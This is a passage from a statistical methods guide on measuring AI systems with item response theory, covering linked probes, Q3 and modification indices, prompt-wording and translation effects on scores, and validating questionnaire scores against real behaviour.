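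*Critical Values for Yen's Q3* (Christensen, Makransky and Horton, 2017) describes how such links arise in questionnaires for people. Sometimes one answer settles another, since anyone who can walk several miles can also walk one. In other cases, two items are the same question in slightly different words. Asking an AI system several probes in one conversation adds another link. Separate sessions remove it, but ten questions about one medical scenario will still all depend on how the system interprets that scenario. Generated probe sets are especially likely to contain linked probes, because a language model asked for 200 risky requests may produce a few dozen ideas with the names and places changed.

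### What 200 probes are worth

Take 200 probes that consist of 20 scenarios in 10 variants each. Suppose that answers to variants of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5 once θ is known. The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which corrects for near-copies among AI systems, works for related probes too, with m as the number of variants. Survey statisticians call it the design effect, and here it is

1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5

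The 200 probes therefore carry roughly as much information as 200/5.5 = 36 independent probes, and the true standard error is √5.5 = 2.3 times the reported one. If all the probes have a = 1.5 and are located at the system's position, the reported standard error is 0.09 and the true one is 0.22. For the 2PL, this correction is an approximation that assumes all the probes are about equally informative and every pair of variants has the same residual correlation.

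Writing more variants of each scenario hardly helps. If the variants have a correlation of 0.5, ten of them are equivalent to 1.8 independent probes, and no number of variants can exceed two. The same 200 probes spread over 100 scenarios, with two variants each, would be equivalent to 133 independent probes.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured the effect with Anthropic's models on three benchmarks that have grouped questions. The last column below shows the correlation that the design-effect formula implies if all groups are the same size.

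| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | What a group shares | True error ÷ naive error | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | A passage of text | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | One problem in several languages | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | A passage of text | 1.10 | 0.09 |

DROP and RACE-H both consist of questions about passages, yet the correction is large for one and small for the other, so measuring the correlation is better than assuming it. These errors are for average scores, not for θ. Part of the correlation comes from some passages being harder than others, which an item response model accounts for in the locations b. The correlation that matters for θ is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests.

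### Yen's Q3

The most common check is Q3, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen proposed in 1984:

1. Fit the model and estimate θ for every system.
2. Subtract the predicted probability from each coded answer, which leaves the residual d = y − P.
3. For each pair of probes, correlate the two sets of residuals across the systems.

If a pair of probes has a clearly positive Q3, systems that said yes to one more readily than their θ predicts also tended to do so on the other.

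Q3 is slightly negative on average even when the probes are independent. Under the Rasch model, the maximum-likelihood θ makes each system's residuals add to zero, so if one residual is high, the others must be a little low. With n probes of equal variance, the average Q3 is exactly −1/(n − 1). For seven questions this is −0.167, and *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) reports averages of −0.163 and −0.164 on two seven-question scales about using computers and mobile devices. No pair had a Q3 above 0.20, but two pairs on the computer scale were more than 0.20 above the average. One of these, about internet connections and external devices, had a raw Q3 of only about 0.06. Refitting without one question from each pair didn't change the main results.

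The same arithmetic makes the average Q3 useless for detecting clusters. The residuals must add up to zero no matter how strongly the probes are related, so slightly negative correlations between scenarios offset the positive ones within them. In the example with 20 scenarios, only 900 of the 19,900 pairs are within a scenario. The average Q3 would be about −0.005, even though the standard error is less than half what it should be. Other scoring methods relax this constraint a little, but the average still detects clusters poorly.

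Li and colleagues calculated Q3 for the question banks of ATLAS, their adaptive test. The mean was between 0.002 and 0.011 on all five benchmarks. On HellaSwag it was 0.004, with 1.0% of pairs more than 0.20 above the mean and 0.2% more than 0.30 above it. TruthfulQA had the largest share of pairs more than 0.20 above the mean, at 2.1%. Because the calibration used thousands of models, few of these high values are due to chance. Li and colleagues suggest that shared templates or topics cause them, and conclude that the problem is confined to a small subset of pairs.

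Even a small share of pairs can involve every question. If HellaSwag's 5,600 questions fell into linked groups of 57, each question would be linked to 56 others, and about 1% of all pairs would be linked. A single block of 560 linked questions, with no links elsewhere, would also give about 1%. Counting how many others each question is linked to would distinguish the two cases.

### Q3 with few systems

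With 30 systems, the Q3 of two unrelated probes has a standard error of about 0.19. Roughly 14% of pairs would exceed 0.20 by chance, or about 2,900 pairs among 200 probes. Published studies of human questionnaires have used cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.7. Christensen and colleagues simulated 200 to 1,000 people independently answering 10 to 20 questions, and found that the largest Q3 expected by chance falls with the number of people and rises with the number of questions. Because no single cut-off suits every study, they recommend simulating data from the fitted model to see how high Q3 goes when the questions are independent.

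A researcher can still detect clusters with a small panel if they know in advance which probes might belong together. Averaging Q3 over the 900 within-scenario pairs reduces the chance error from 0.19 to about 0.006, though the error is somewhat larger if the panel contains near-copies. The researcher can then shuffle the scenario labels many times and check whether the real grouping gives a higher average than the shuffled ones.

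Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treated 48 responses by a language model to the same prompt as the respondents, and the yes/no criteria of a grading rubric as the probes. They grouped pairs of criteria by the similarity of their wording. For each pair, they estimated the quality of a response from the remaining criteria, so that the pair couldn't influence the estimate. Errors in that estimate push Q3 upwards, because they affect both residuals in the same direction. To correct for this, they generated ten artificial data sets for each prompt, in which the answers were independent, and put them through the same steps.

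Among the pairs with the most similar wording, the test flagged 18.5% as redundant, compared with 11.2% in the artificial data. Among the least similar pairs, both figures were 3.7%. The average Q3 across all pairs was 0.045, below the 0.061 in the artificial data, so the average alone would suggest no problem. The excess in flagged pairs was largest for two collections of machine-generated rubrics, on medicine (23.5% against 11.6%) and science (20.2% against 12.2%). RubricBench, which people wrote, also had an excess (16.4% against 10.7%), so overlapping criteria are not limited to machine-generated rubrics.

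### Modification indices

Hardy and colleagues used a more formal test on their leaderboard data. They assume that a continuous tendency lies behind each yes/no answer. Let ψ be the covariance between what is left of two such tendencies after the traits have explained what they can. The ordinary model fixes ψ at 0. The test measures how steeply the log-likelihood would rise if ψ could move away from 0. With U for this slope and V for the information about ψ, after allowing for the other parameters, the modification index and the expected change in ψ are

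MI = U²/V

expected change = U/V

If ψ is 0, MI follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. The expected change, rescaled to a correlation, shows the size and direction of the dependence. It is positive if the two answers go together more than the traits predict, and negative if they go together less. A negative value can occur when a probe is keyed wrongly or depends on a second trait.

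The index depends heavily on panel size. If the tendencies were directly observable, V would be about equal to the number of systems, N, and MI would be about N times the squared residual correlation. A correlation of 0.036 would then be significant with 3,000 systems, but it would have to reach 0.36 with 30. Yes/no answers contain less information, so the real thresholds are higher. According to Hardy and colleagues, the test's false-alarm rate is about right with at least 200 respondents and no more than about 50 probes. They had around 3,000 submissions in each analysis and repeated the test on 400 random samples of questions to separate patterns that recur from chance results in a single sample.

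A high index doesn't identify the cause. If some systems habitually ignore the required answer format, all the probes that use that format will share unexplained failures, whatever their subject. Changing how the researcher extracts the answers might then help, but rewriting one of the questions wouldn't.

### Why redundant probes look like the best ones

Clusters also distort the discriminations, because a probe gets a high discrimination when its answers correlate with answers to the other probes. Suppose a test has ten unrelated probes and ten variants of one scenario, and all twenty measure the trait equally well, with a true discrimination of 0.85. The tendencies behind the answers correlate at 0.2 between unrelated probes and at 0.6 between variants. Fitting a single factor to these correlations by least squares and converting the result to the 2PL gives a discrimination of about 2.0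 for each variant and 0.56 for each unrelated probe. The estimated θ therefore mostly reflects how systems respond to one scenario.

Because information depends on a², each variant appears about 13 times as informative as an unrelated probe at the same location, so an adaptive test will choose the variants first. Li and colleagues pick at random from the five most informative questions, which doesn't help when all five come from the same scenario. After ten variants at the system's position, the test would report a standard error of about 0.32, but the true figure is about 1.5, which is larger than the typical spread of the panel. Allowing only one variant per scenario in each test avoids the repetition, but the discriminations still need refitting.

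The distortion is much milder when all clusters are the same size. With 20 scenarios of ten variants each and the same correlations, the estimated discrimination would be about 0.90 for every probe, close to the true 0.85, but the standard errors would still be far too small.

### Removing, modelling or resampling the clusters

The simplest remedy is to keep one probe from each cluster and refit the model. This corrects the discriminations and the standard errors, but it discards data. With one variant from each of the 20 scenarios and a = 1.5, the standard error is 0.30, compared with 0.22 for a correct analysis of all 200 probes. Dropping probes is the best choice when they are near-exact copies, which add almost no information.

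A testlet model keeps all the probes and adds a cluster effect to the 2PL:

P(1) = σ(a(θ − b + u))

Each system has one u per scenario, shared by all variants of that scenario. In the model, these effects follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_u. If σ_u is 0, the model reduces to the ordinary 2PL. The bifactor model of Hardy and colleagues is more general, because each probe can have its own discrimination for the cluster effect.

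With 30 systems and 20 scenarios, there are 600 values of u to average over, so the model takes longer to fit and depends more on its priors. Using the same σ_u for all scenarios adds only one parameter, which is usually all that a small panel can support. The researcher also has to specify the clusters, and any they miss will still make the intervals too narrow.

The third option is to keep the score and correct only its standard error. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, does this for benchmark scores by resampling whole clusters instead of single answers. For θ, the researcher would draw 20 scenarios at random with replacement, keep all ten variants of each, recalculate θ and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The standard deviation of these θ values is the new standard error. Resampling single probes would treat the variants as independent again.

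Miller gives a formula that does the same job for average scores without resampling. The corresponding formula for θ, with the probes' parameters known, is

SE = √(Σ R²) / I(θ)

where R is the sum of a(y − P) over the probes in one scenario, and the outer sum runs over scenarios. Suppose all 200 probes have a = 1 and b = 0, and a system says yes to eight of the ten variants in half the scenarios and to two of ten in the other half. Its θ is 0, so the model expects five yeses per scenario, and every R is +3 or −3. The corrected standard error is √180/50 = 0.27, while the usual formula gives 0.14.

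This correction works even for a single system, as long as the probes' parameters are already known. But it doesn't fix inflated discriminations, so the score may still give too much weight to one scenario. It also needs a fair number of clusters. With 20 scenarios, the corrected standard error is uncertain by about 16%, and with five it would be about 35%.

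## Measuring how far the score depends on prompt wording

All the standard errors so far apply to a test with one fixed wording. The same system might get a different score if the instruction changed from "Answer yes or no" to "Reply with a single word, yes or no", and adding probes in the original wording wouldn't reveal this. To measure this effect, the researcher has to vary the wording and include it as a variable in the statistical model.

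A wording here is one complete way of presenting the questionnaire, including the instruction, the option labels and the phrasing of the probes. All the wordings must ask for the same thing. A system told to be cautious counts as a different respondent, so it needs a separate row in the response matrix.

### Adding the wording to the 2PL

A system may refuse to explain lock-picking, then agree when the researcher words the request slightly differently. The change may come from sampling noise, since language models normally draw each token at random according to its probability, so even an identical prompt can lead to a different answer. The new wording may also have made the system more lenient on every probe, or it may have made this one request sound more innocent without affecting the others.

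The 2PL already allows for sampling noise, because it predicts a probability and not a fixed answer. The two kinds of shift each need a new term:

P(1) = σ(a(θ + u − b − d))

The system-by-wording effect u shifts a system's answers to every probe in a given wording, as if its trait level had changed. The probe-by-wording effect d shifts the location of a single probe. For a system at θ = 0 and a request with a = 1.5 and b = 0, the probability of a refusal is 0.50 when both effects are zero. It rises to 0.65 if u is 0.4, and falls to 0.35 if d is 0.4 instead. If u averages zero over the wordings, θ is the system's average position across them.

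Rephrasing each probe separately mostly produces many different values of d, which largely cancel out over a long questionnaire. Changing the shared instruction can produce a u, which doesn't cancel out because it applies to every probe in that wording.

Many researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero. The system then picks the most probable token at every step, which removes most of the sampling noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites work in which accuracy at temperature zero still varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to nine percentage points. A new wording changes the probabilities themselves, so u and d also remain, and temperature zero can magnify them. If the probability of a yes is 0.52 in one wording and 0.48 in another, the share of yes answers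 differs by only four points with random sampling. At temperature zero, the answer switches from always yes to always no.

Repeating a test in the same wording does not show how much the wording affects the score. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) points out that if a language model that grades answers always gives the same verdict to the same prompt, two runs will agree perfectly, however poor its verdicts are. When Zhu simulated such a judge with three phrasings of its instructions, the analysis detected the variance due to phrasing, with an average estimate of 0.177. But the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.183 across simulated studies, so a single study with three phrasings cannot estimate the size of the effect precisely.

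### What a single wording costs

Suppose the probes alone give a standard error of 0.20, which takes about 45 well-placed probes with a = 1.5, and u has a standard deviation σ_u of 0.40 across wordings. With W wordings, the error in the system's average position is

√(SE² + σ_u²/W)

| Design | Calculation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 45 probes, one wording | √(0.04 + 0.16) | 0.45 |
| 90 probes, one wording | √(0.02 + 0.16) | 0.42 |
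| 45 probes spread over eight wordings | √(0.04 + 0.16/8) | 0.24 |

Doubling the number of probes barely reduces the error, but spreading the original 45 over eight wordings, with five or six probes in each, nearly halves it. Shifts that affect only a single probe matter much less. If these shifts, d, have a standard deviation of 0.5, they add about 0.5²/45 to the squared error, which raises the error with eight wordings from 0.24 to 0.26.

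The usual confidence interval also becomes less reliable as the test gets longer. With 45 probes in one wording, the nominal 95% interval of ±0.39 contains the average position only 62% of the time. With 90 probes, the interval shrinks to ±0.28 and the coverage falls to 49%. Messing found the same pattern in comparisons of chatbot answers from the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but their coverage was only 78% with 2,000.

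Sensitivity to wording also lets developers manipulate scores. A developer who tries eight wordings and publishes the highest score gains about 0.57 on average in this example, because the largest of eight normal draws is typically 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. Messing calculates that a developer who submits 27 variants to Chatbot Arena and reports only the best would gain 56 Elo points with one judge and one prompt, and 32 with an average over three judges and five prompts.

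The probes given in each wording should have a similar mix of topics, locations and keying directions, because the mix matters here as it does in adaptive testing. All systems should also get the same combinations of probe and wording, so that effects the systems share cancel when we compare them.

Five or six probes per wording are too few to measure σ_u, because each wording's score would have a standard error of about 0.57. Measuring σ_u takes a pilot study in which every probe appears in every wording. With W wordings, the estimate from one system is uncertain by roughly 1/√(2(W − 1)), which is 50% with three wordings, 27% with eight and 16% with 20. If all the systems in a panel are about equally sensitive to wording, pooling them gives a much better estimate. Separating d from sampling noise also requires asking the same probe in the same wording more than once. *Ask Which, Not How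 Good* (2026) uses three runs for a similar reason, since noise cannot be measured from a single run.

### How large the effects are

Researchers began to model prompt templates this way in 2024, when *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues) introduced PromptEval. It fits a Rasch-type model to one language model at a time, treating prompt templates as the test-takers. A template's position on the scale corresponds to θ + u. In a more elaborate version, this position depends on features of the template, such as its line breaks and colons, so PromptEval can predict how a rarely used template will perform. Each template needs only a small, balanced sample of the questions. PromptEval estimated how accuracy was distributed over 100 templates using as many answers as two ordinary runs of MMLU. But it has no d, so it assumes that a template makes all the questions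 easier or harder by the same amount.

Maia Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on MMLU with all 100 templates. Within a single subject, the best and worst templates typically differed by about ten percentage points. Because the extremes of 100 normal draws are usually about five standard deviations apart, this gap corresponds to a standard deviation of about two points. Averaged over all 57 subjects, the differences were small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Most of the wording effect on this benchmark evidently cancels across subjects.

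The best template also differed from model to model. This makes comparisons harder because changing the template can change the models' ranking, which an equal shift in all their scores would not do. When Maia Polo and colleagues varied the instructions to a judge that scored four similar models, some templates raised all four models' scores, but the ranking still changed in 36% of the templates.

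Messing splits the error of a benchmark average into parts due to the questions, the prompts, the models, the judges and their combinations. For MMLU, he used 200 questions, four prompts, three models, three temperatures and eight repetitions. The prompt terms made up 2.7% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the questions. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four prompts. These shares apply to an average over four prompts, and the prompt share would be nearer 10% with a single prompt. Adding questions would also raise the prompt share, because it reduces only the error due to the questions.

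A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the output limit cut off many of the answers. Messing excluded this prompt because it broke his rule that variants must keep the same task, content and answer format. If he had kept it and scored the incomplete answers as wrong, the prompt share would have been 70%. The size of a wording effect therefore depends heavily on which prompts count as versions of the same question.

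On the safety benchmark AILuminate, Messing varied the judges' instructions, not the requests to the systems. The instructions' overall effect accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, but the interaction between instructions and judge accounted for 12.4%. The instructions changed different judges' verdicts in different directions, and these changes cancelled in the average. The 12.4% figure is closer to what u measures, so a small average effect of wording gives little assurance that rankings of individual systems are reliable.

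For agents, changing the scaffold can affect the score much as rewording a prompt does. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models, under six scaffolds, at the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The published intervals, which reflect only variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, separated four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking, but no pair was separated once he included variation between tasks and scaffolds.

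Effects on personality questionnaires appear to be much larger, at least for small models. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the Big Five Inventory, which has 44 items rated from 1 to 5. Each model played five fictional people. For each person, the researchers combined five versions of the description, five task instructions, five phrasings of the item and five sets of option symbols, such as 1–5 or A–E, for a total of 3,125 prompts per item across all five people. They read the probability of each option directly instead of sampling answers, so the results contain no sampling noise.

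One study measured how far probability has to move along the rating scale to turn one distribution of answers into another. For two prompts with the same intended meaning, the average distance was 0.50 rating steps for the most stable model and 1.05 for the least stable. Instructions and option symbols usually mattered more than the phrasing of the item or the person. Because every item shares the instruction and the symbols, these are the parts of the prompt most likely to produce an effect common to all items (u).

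Schwager and colleagues then compared the variation due to the four kinds of rewording with the variation due to the five people:

artefact share = Σ R²(rewordings) / (Σ R²(rewordings) + R²(person))

where each R² is the share of the total variation that one component explains. The artefact share exceeded 50% for many items, even in the 14-billion-parameter models. The figure depends on the choice of people, though. A description that mentions yoga, coding and coffee may say little about how often someone starts quarrels, and if the five people hardly differ on an item, even a small wording effect will dominate. The instructions aren't perfectly equivalent either. One tells the model to respond in a way that matches its description, and another asks how much it agrees with the statement, so part of their effect may reflect how firmly they tell the model to stay in character.

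These results also concern single items, so they combine u and d. If the shifts are mostly d, a score based on all 44 items could be fairly stable. Adding up the items for each wording and comparing the totals would show whether it is. A small wording effect isn't always a good sign, because a system that ignores the question will also give very consistent answers. The smallest Llama model barely reacted to some parts of the prompt because it largely ignored them.

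*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine larger commercial models on seven psychological questionnaires under two versions of the instructions. Results for GPT-5.4 and its smaller variant changed little, while those for other models changed more, sometimes in only one language. The two versions were run about ten weeks apart, so provider updates may explain some of the changes. With only two wordings, the study can show that sensitivity differs between models but can't reliably estimate σ_u for any of them.

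### When a new version changes single probes

If a probe works differently in two groups or versions at the same trait level, psychometricians call this differential item functioning, or DIF. In the formula above, DIF is a d that all systems share. *Measurement invariance* is the requirement that there be none. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives the standard definition, which for a yes/no probe amounts to

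P(1 | θ, version) = P(1 | θ)

DIF means that a system with the same θ in both languages refuses a particular request more often in one of them. A lower average score in French doesn't by itself indicate DIF, because the systems may really be more lenient in French.

The answers alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. Adding the same number to u and to every d leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the analyst has to assume that some probes, called anchors, have the same location in both versions. Suppose ten requests are each 0.5 units harder to get refused in French than in English, and an eleventh is 1.5 units harder. If the ten are the anchors, the systems are 0.5 units more lenient in French and the eleventh request has a d of 1.0. If the eleventh is the anchor instead, the systems are 1.5 units more lenient in French and the other ten requests each have a d of −1.0.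 Both explanations fit the answers equally well, though the first is simpler.

Translation is a severe test of invariance because it changes every word. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used two translated benchmarks: MGSM, with 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and a 400-question version of MMLU in seven languages. About 100 open language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters answered each benchmark. The researchers fitted the Rasch model, the 2PL and the three-parameter model separately in each language and compared the results.

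Question locations carried over moderately well. Under the Rasch model, the average rank correlation between two languages was 0.50 on MGSM and 0.52 on MMLU. The correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. Discriminations hardly carried over, with an average correlation of about 0.10 on both benchmarks. Estimation noise explains only part of this, because when Dhar and colleagues split the panel in half within one language, the two sets of 2PL discriminations correlated at 0.61. A researcher who translates a questionnaire should therefore not reuse the old discriminations as weights.

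To look for differential item functioning (DIF), researchers in one study chose as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. They then tested the remaining questions for DIF relative to English.

| | MGSM | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested questions with significant DIF | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Average size of the shift in location | 1.14 | 1.50 |

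The percentages exclude the anchors, which are the most stable questions by design. If all the MGSM anchors are free of DIF, about 36% of the whole benchmark is affected. Estimation noise also inflates the average shifts, because they are averages of absolute values. Even so, a shift of one unit is large. On a question with a = 1, it lowers a system's chance of a correct answer from 50% in English to 27%.

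Similar difficulty rankings across languages are not enough to show that individual questions work the same way. Dhar and colleagues describe science questions as more stable across languages because their difficulty ranks agree better, but their breakdown of MMLU shows the most differential item functioning (DIF) in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (45.1%) and the least in the humanities (23.5%). Both can be true if the technical questions differ more from one another in difficulty, since larger shifts can then leave their order intact.

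*The Masked Advantage* (2026) takes the opposite approach to translated questions. It gives every system a separate ability in each language and keeps each question's difficulty the same, so any difference between languages counts as u and none as d. This makes gaps in ability easy to measure, because the difficulties cancel. If the shifts found by Dhar and colleagues go in both directions, they will also largely cancel over many questions. If translation makes most questions harder, the effect of poor translation will appear as lower ability.

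A researcher who finds a probe with DIF can retranslate it, drop it or give it a separate location in each version. A panel of 30 systems can reveal only large shifts. Each location has a standard error of about 0.4, so the difference between two versions has a standard error of up to 0.57, or less if the same systems answer both.

### An average, or a family of tendencies

In the formula, θ is a system's average over wordings, but researchers disagree about whether this average is a property of the system. Messing treats prompts as a random sample of those a researcher might have used. On this view, any single wording gives a noisy reading of one underlying quantity, just as any single probe does. The alternative view is that a system has no general position on refusal or politics, only separate tendencies that different prompts bring out.

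Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, come close to the second view. They gave five models the Political Compass, a questionnaire with an economic and a social axis, in English, Spanish and French. Four or five of the ten pairwise rankings in English reversed in the other languages. They conclude that such audits measure outcomes tied to a language and an instrument, not a political attribute that exists independently of language. The result is striking, because two unrelated rankings of five models would disagree on five pairs on average. But the study covers only five models, and some of the reversals involved models with nearly equal scores. The paper also cites a study by Weeber and colleagues, which tested six models in five European languages and found hardly any differences between languages.

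Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, reports the most extreme figures. Eight models rated 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or the loss of memory between conversations, through five instruments, including choices between pairs and questions about how much of one outcome the model would trade for another. The main analysis covers five models because the other three gave too few usable answers. Only 12.4% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's carried over between instruments, and the other 87.6% depended on the instrument. With all five instruments, the reliability of a model's ranking of the outcomes was 0.35. Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments. By the same arithmetic, a single instrument has a reliability of about 0.10. However, these instruments differ far more than paraphrases do, and a choice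 between two outcomes may not measure the same thing as an exchange rate.

Psychologists had a similar argument about people. According to *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), Mischel and Shoda challenged purely trait-based models in 1995 by arguing that behaviour varies systematically with the situation. Fleeson replied in 2001 that a trait is a distribution of momentary states. He found that stable differences between people typically explain only 20–40% of the variance in moment-to-moment behaviour. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) writes behaviour as a stable level plus a response to the situation plus noise, the same structure as θ + u with sampling noise.

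A trait can exist even when the share is low. If stable differences explain 30% of the variance on one occasion, the average of 20 independent occasions has a reliability of 20 × 0.3/(1 + 19 × 0.3) = 0.90. Shao and colleagues also found a stable component across languages. A classifier trained on the nine systems' answers in one language identified the systems from their answers in the other with up to 78% accuracy, compared with 11% by guessing. But switching languages raised some scores and lowered others, and these changes differed between systems, so a single correction for language wouldn't make the results comparable.

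Whether the average is useful depends mainly on whether the wording effects follow a pattern. Suppose two systems both have an average strictness of 0 and a σ_u of 0.4. The first system's strictness varies unpredictably from one paraphrase to the next, while the second's is +0.4 in every English wording and −0.4 in every French one. The average and its spread summarize the first system well, but the second system's average matches neither what English speakers get nor what French speakers get, and averaging over more wordings wouldn't help.

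The two views lead to different reports:

| | Average over prompts | Family of tendencies |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher must define | The population of prompts and the method of sampling from it | Each condition, such as the language or type of instruction |
| Score | One θ per system, plus σ_u | One θ per system and condition |
| Standard error | Includes the spread between wordings | Applies within one condition |
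| Claims about new prompts | Allowed within the stated population | Limited to the tested conditions |

For most questionnaires, it works best to average over paraphrases, since nobody has a reason to prefer one over another, and to report separate scores for conditions that users can recognise, such as languages. The researcher should write down the population of prompts before testing starts, because decisions like the one about Messing's fifth prompt can change the result a great deal.

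### When one score is not enough

Even a precise average can poorly predict the system's position under a new wording. With 45 probes over eight wordings, the 95% interval for the average position is about ±0.48. The interval for the position under a new wording must also include σ_u, which widens it to ±1.96 × √(0.06 + 0.16) = ±0.92. Using more wordings would narrow the first interval but could never bring the second below ±0.78.

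The effect of wording on comparisons can be measured by how often it reverses the order of two systems. If each system has an independent u with a standard deviation of 0.40, their order reverses in about 4% of wordings when their averages are one unit apart, and in about 19% when they are half a unit apart. If many of the pairs that matter to the reader reverse this often, a single ranking is misleading, even if every average is accurate. The researcher should then show the scores for each wording or group the systems into broad bands.

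Some studies summarise the same problem in one reliability figure, the share of variance due to stable differences between systems. This figure is hard to estimate from a small panel. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether safety scores carried over between four scaffolds and four benchmarks, and obtained 0.25 with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The interval is wide because the analysis included only five models. Counting reversals is similarly imprecise with five models, but it shows which pairs are affected.

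For a safety decision, the extremes may matter more than the average score. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reporting quantiles across prompts, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles. For a system with an average strictness of 0 and a σ_u of 0.40, the most lenient 5% of wordings put its strictness below −0.66. Under those wordings, the chance that it refuses a request with a = 1.5 and b = 0 drops from 50% to 27% or less. Someone who tries 20 wordings at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one wording in that lenient 5%.

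## Testing whether the score predicts behaviour outside the test

Averaging over wordings makes a score more stable, but a stable score can still be a poor predictor of what a system does outside the questionnaire. A strictness score of 1.0 ± 0.2 is useful only if systems with higher scores refuse more of the requests people send them.

### Why good fit isn't enough

Suppose 20 probes ask systems whether they agree with statements such as "I decline requests that could help someone do harm". Suppose also that the systems differ in how cautious they make themselves sound, and that this is unrelated to how often they refuse. The 2PL could fit these answers perfectly, with a single trait, uncorrelated residuals and narrow intervals. That trait would still be self-presentation rather than strictness. The likelihood uses only the 0s and 1s and doesn't depend on what we call θ, so no calculation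 on the response matrix can tell these two traits apart.

Capability scores also need to be checked against performance outside the test. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the capability index published by the research group Epoch AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

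### Designing a validation study

A validation study compares the score with a criterion, which is a behaviour outside the test that the score should predict. For refusal strictness, the criterion could be the share of 200 real user requests, none of them from the questionnaire, that each system refuses.

Before collecting the criterion data, the researcher should write down which score is expected to predict which behaviour, in which direction, and the smallest correlation that would count as success. Six trait scores and five tasks give 30 possible correlations, and one or two will usually be significant at the 5% level by chance.

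The criterion should also differ from the questionnaire in task and format. If both consist of yes/no questions, a habit of saying yes can make them correlate even when neither measures strictness. Free-text replies to ordinary requests avoid this problem. People should code at least some of the replies, because a language-model judge may share biases with the systems it judges.

Holding out probes alone is a weak test, because any stable quirk of a system will carry over to similar probes. A stronger test also holds out systems. The researcher estimates the probes' parameters and the link between score and behaviour on one group of systems, then predicts the behaviour of systems outside that group. Leaving out a whole model family at a time keeps near-copies of a model from appearing in both groups, which would make the predictions look more accurate than they are.

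The last requirement is a comparison with simple baselines. If the raw share of yes answers predicts behaviour as well as θ does, the item response model has added nothing to the prediction. General capability is another important baseline, because more capable systems differ from weaker ones in many ways at once. The partial correlation between score s and behaviour b, with capability c held constant, is

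r(s, b | c) = (r_sb − r_sc r_bc) / √((1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_bc²))

Suppose a strictness score correlates at 0.6 with refusals, and capability correlates at 0.8 with the score and at 0.7 with refusals. Controlling for capability, the partial correlation between the score and refusals is only 0.09, so the score adds almost nothing to a capability benchmark's prediction of refusals.

A failed prediction is informative only if the study could have succeeded. With 30 independent systems, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.49, and less for anything smaller. Noise also limits the correlation that the researcher can observe:

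observed r = true r × √(reliability of score × reliability of criterion)

With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, even a perfect relationship would give an observed correlation of only about 0.67.

### Human personality traits and behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve instruction-tuned language models two questionnaires designed for people. One measures the Big Five personality traits and the other measures self-regulation, the ability to control oneself in pursuit of a goal. The models then completed tasks adapted from psychology.

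| Behaviour | Task |
|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Choose how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones |
| Social bias | Match names from two social groups with good or bad attributes |
| Honesty about knowledge | Answer factual questions and state a confidence, which is compared with accuracy |
| Consistency of confidence | Review the same answers and state a confidence again |
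| Sycophancy | Answer a moral dilemma, then answer again after a user gives the opposite opinion |

Each model did every task 27 times, with three repetitions for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

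The larger models did somewhat better. The direction was right for 68% of GPT-4o's links and 82% of Qwen3 235B's, but only Qwen's interval excluded 50%. With twelve independent intervals, there is a 46% chance that at least one would exclude the true value by luck, so Qwen's result is weak evidence.

The figures for individual models are also hard to interpret. They come from comparing runs of the same model, whose trait scores vary only with the prompt, the temperature and sampling noise. A perfectly stable trait would hardly vary between these runs, so it couldn't predict differences in behaviour between them, even if more agreeable models were more sycophantic. The human pattern may also be the wrong standard, since agreeable people may give way to others for reasons that don't apply to a language model.

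A second experiment largely avoids both problems because it changes the trait deliberately. Han and colleagues told the models to adopt an agreeable persona, then tested how well questionnaire scores and behaviour predicted whether the persona was active. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that it was active by about 50 (a coefficient of 3.95). The same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03, and by only about 1.4 with the most effective of three persona wordings. A persona with high self-regulation likewise changed the self-reports but had no detectable effect on risk-taking.

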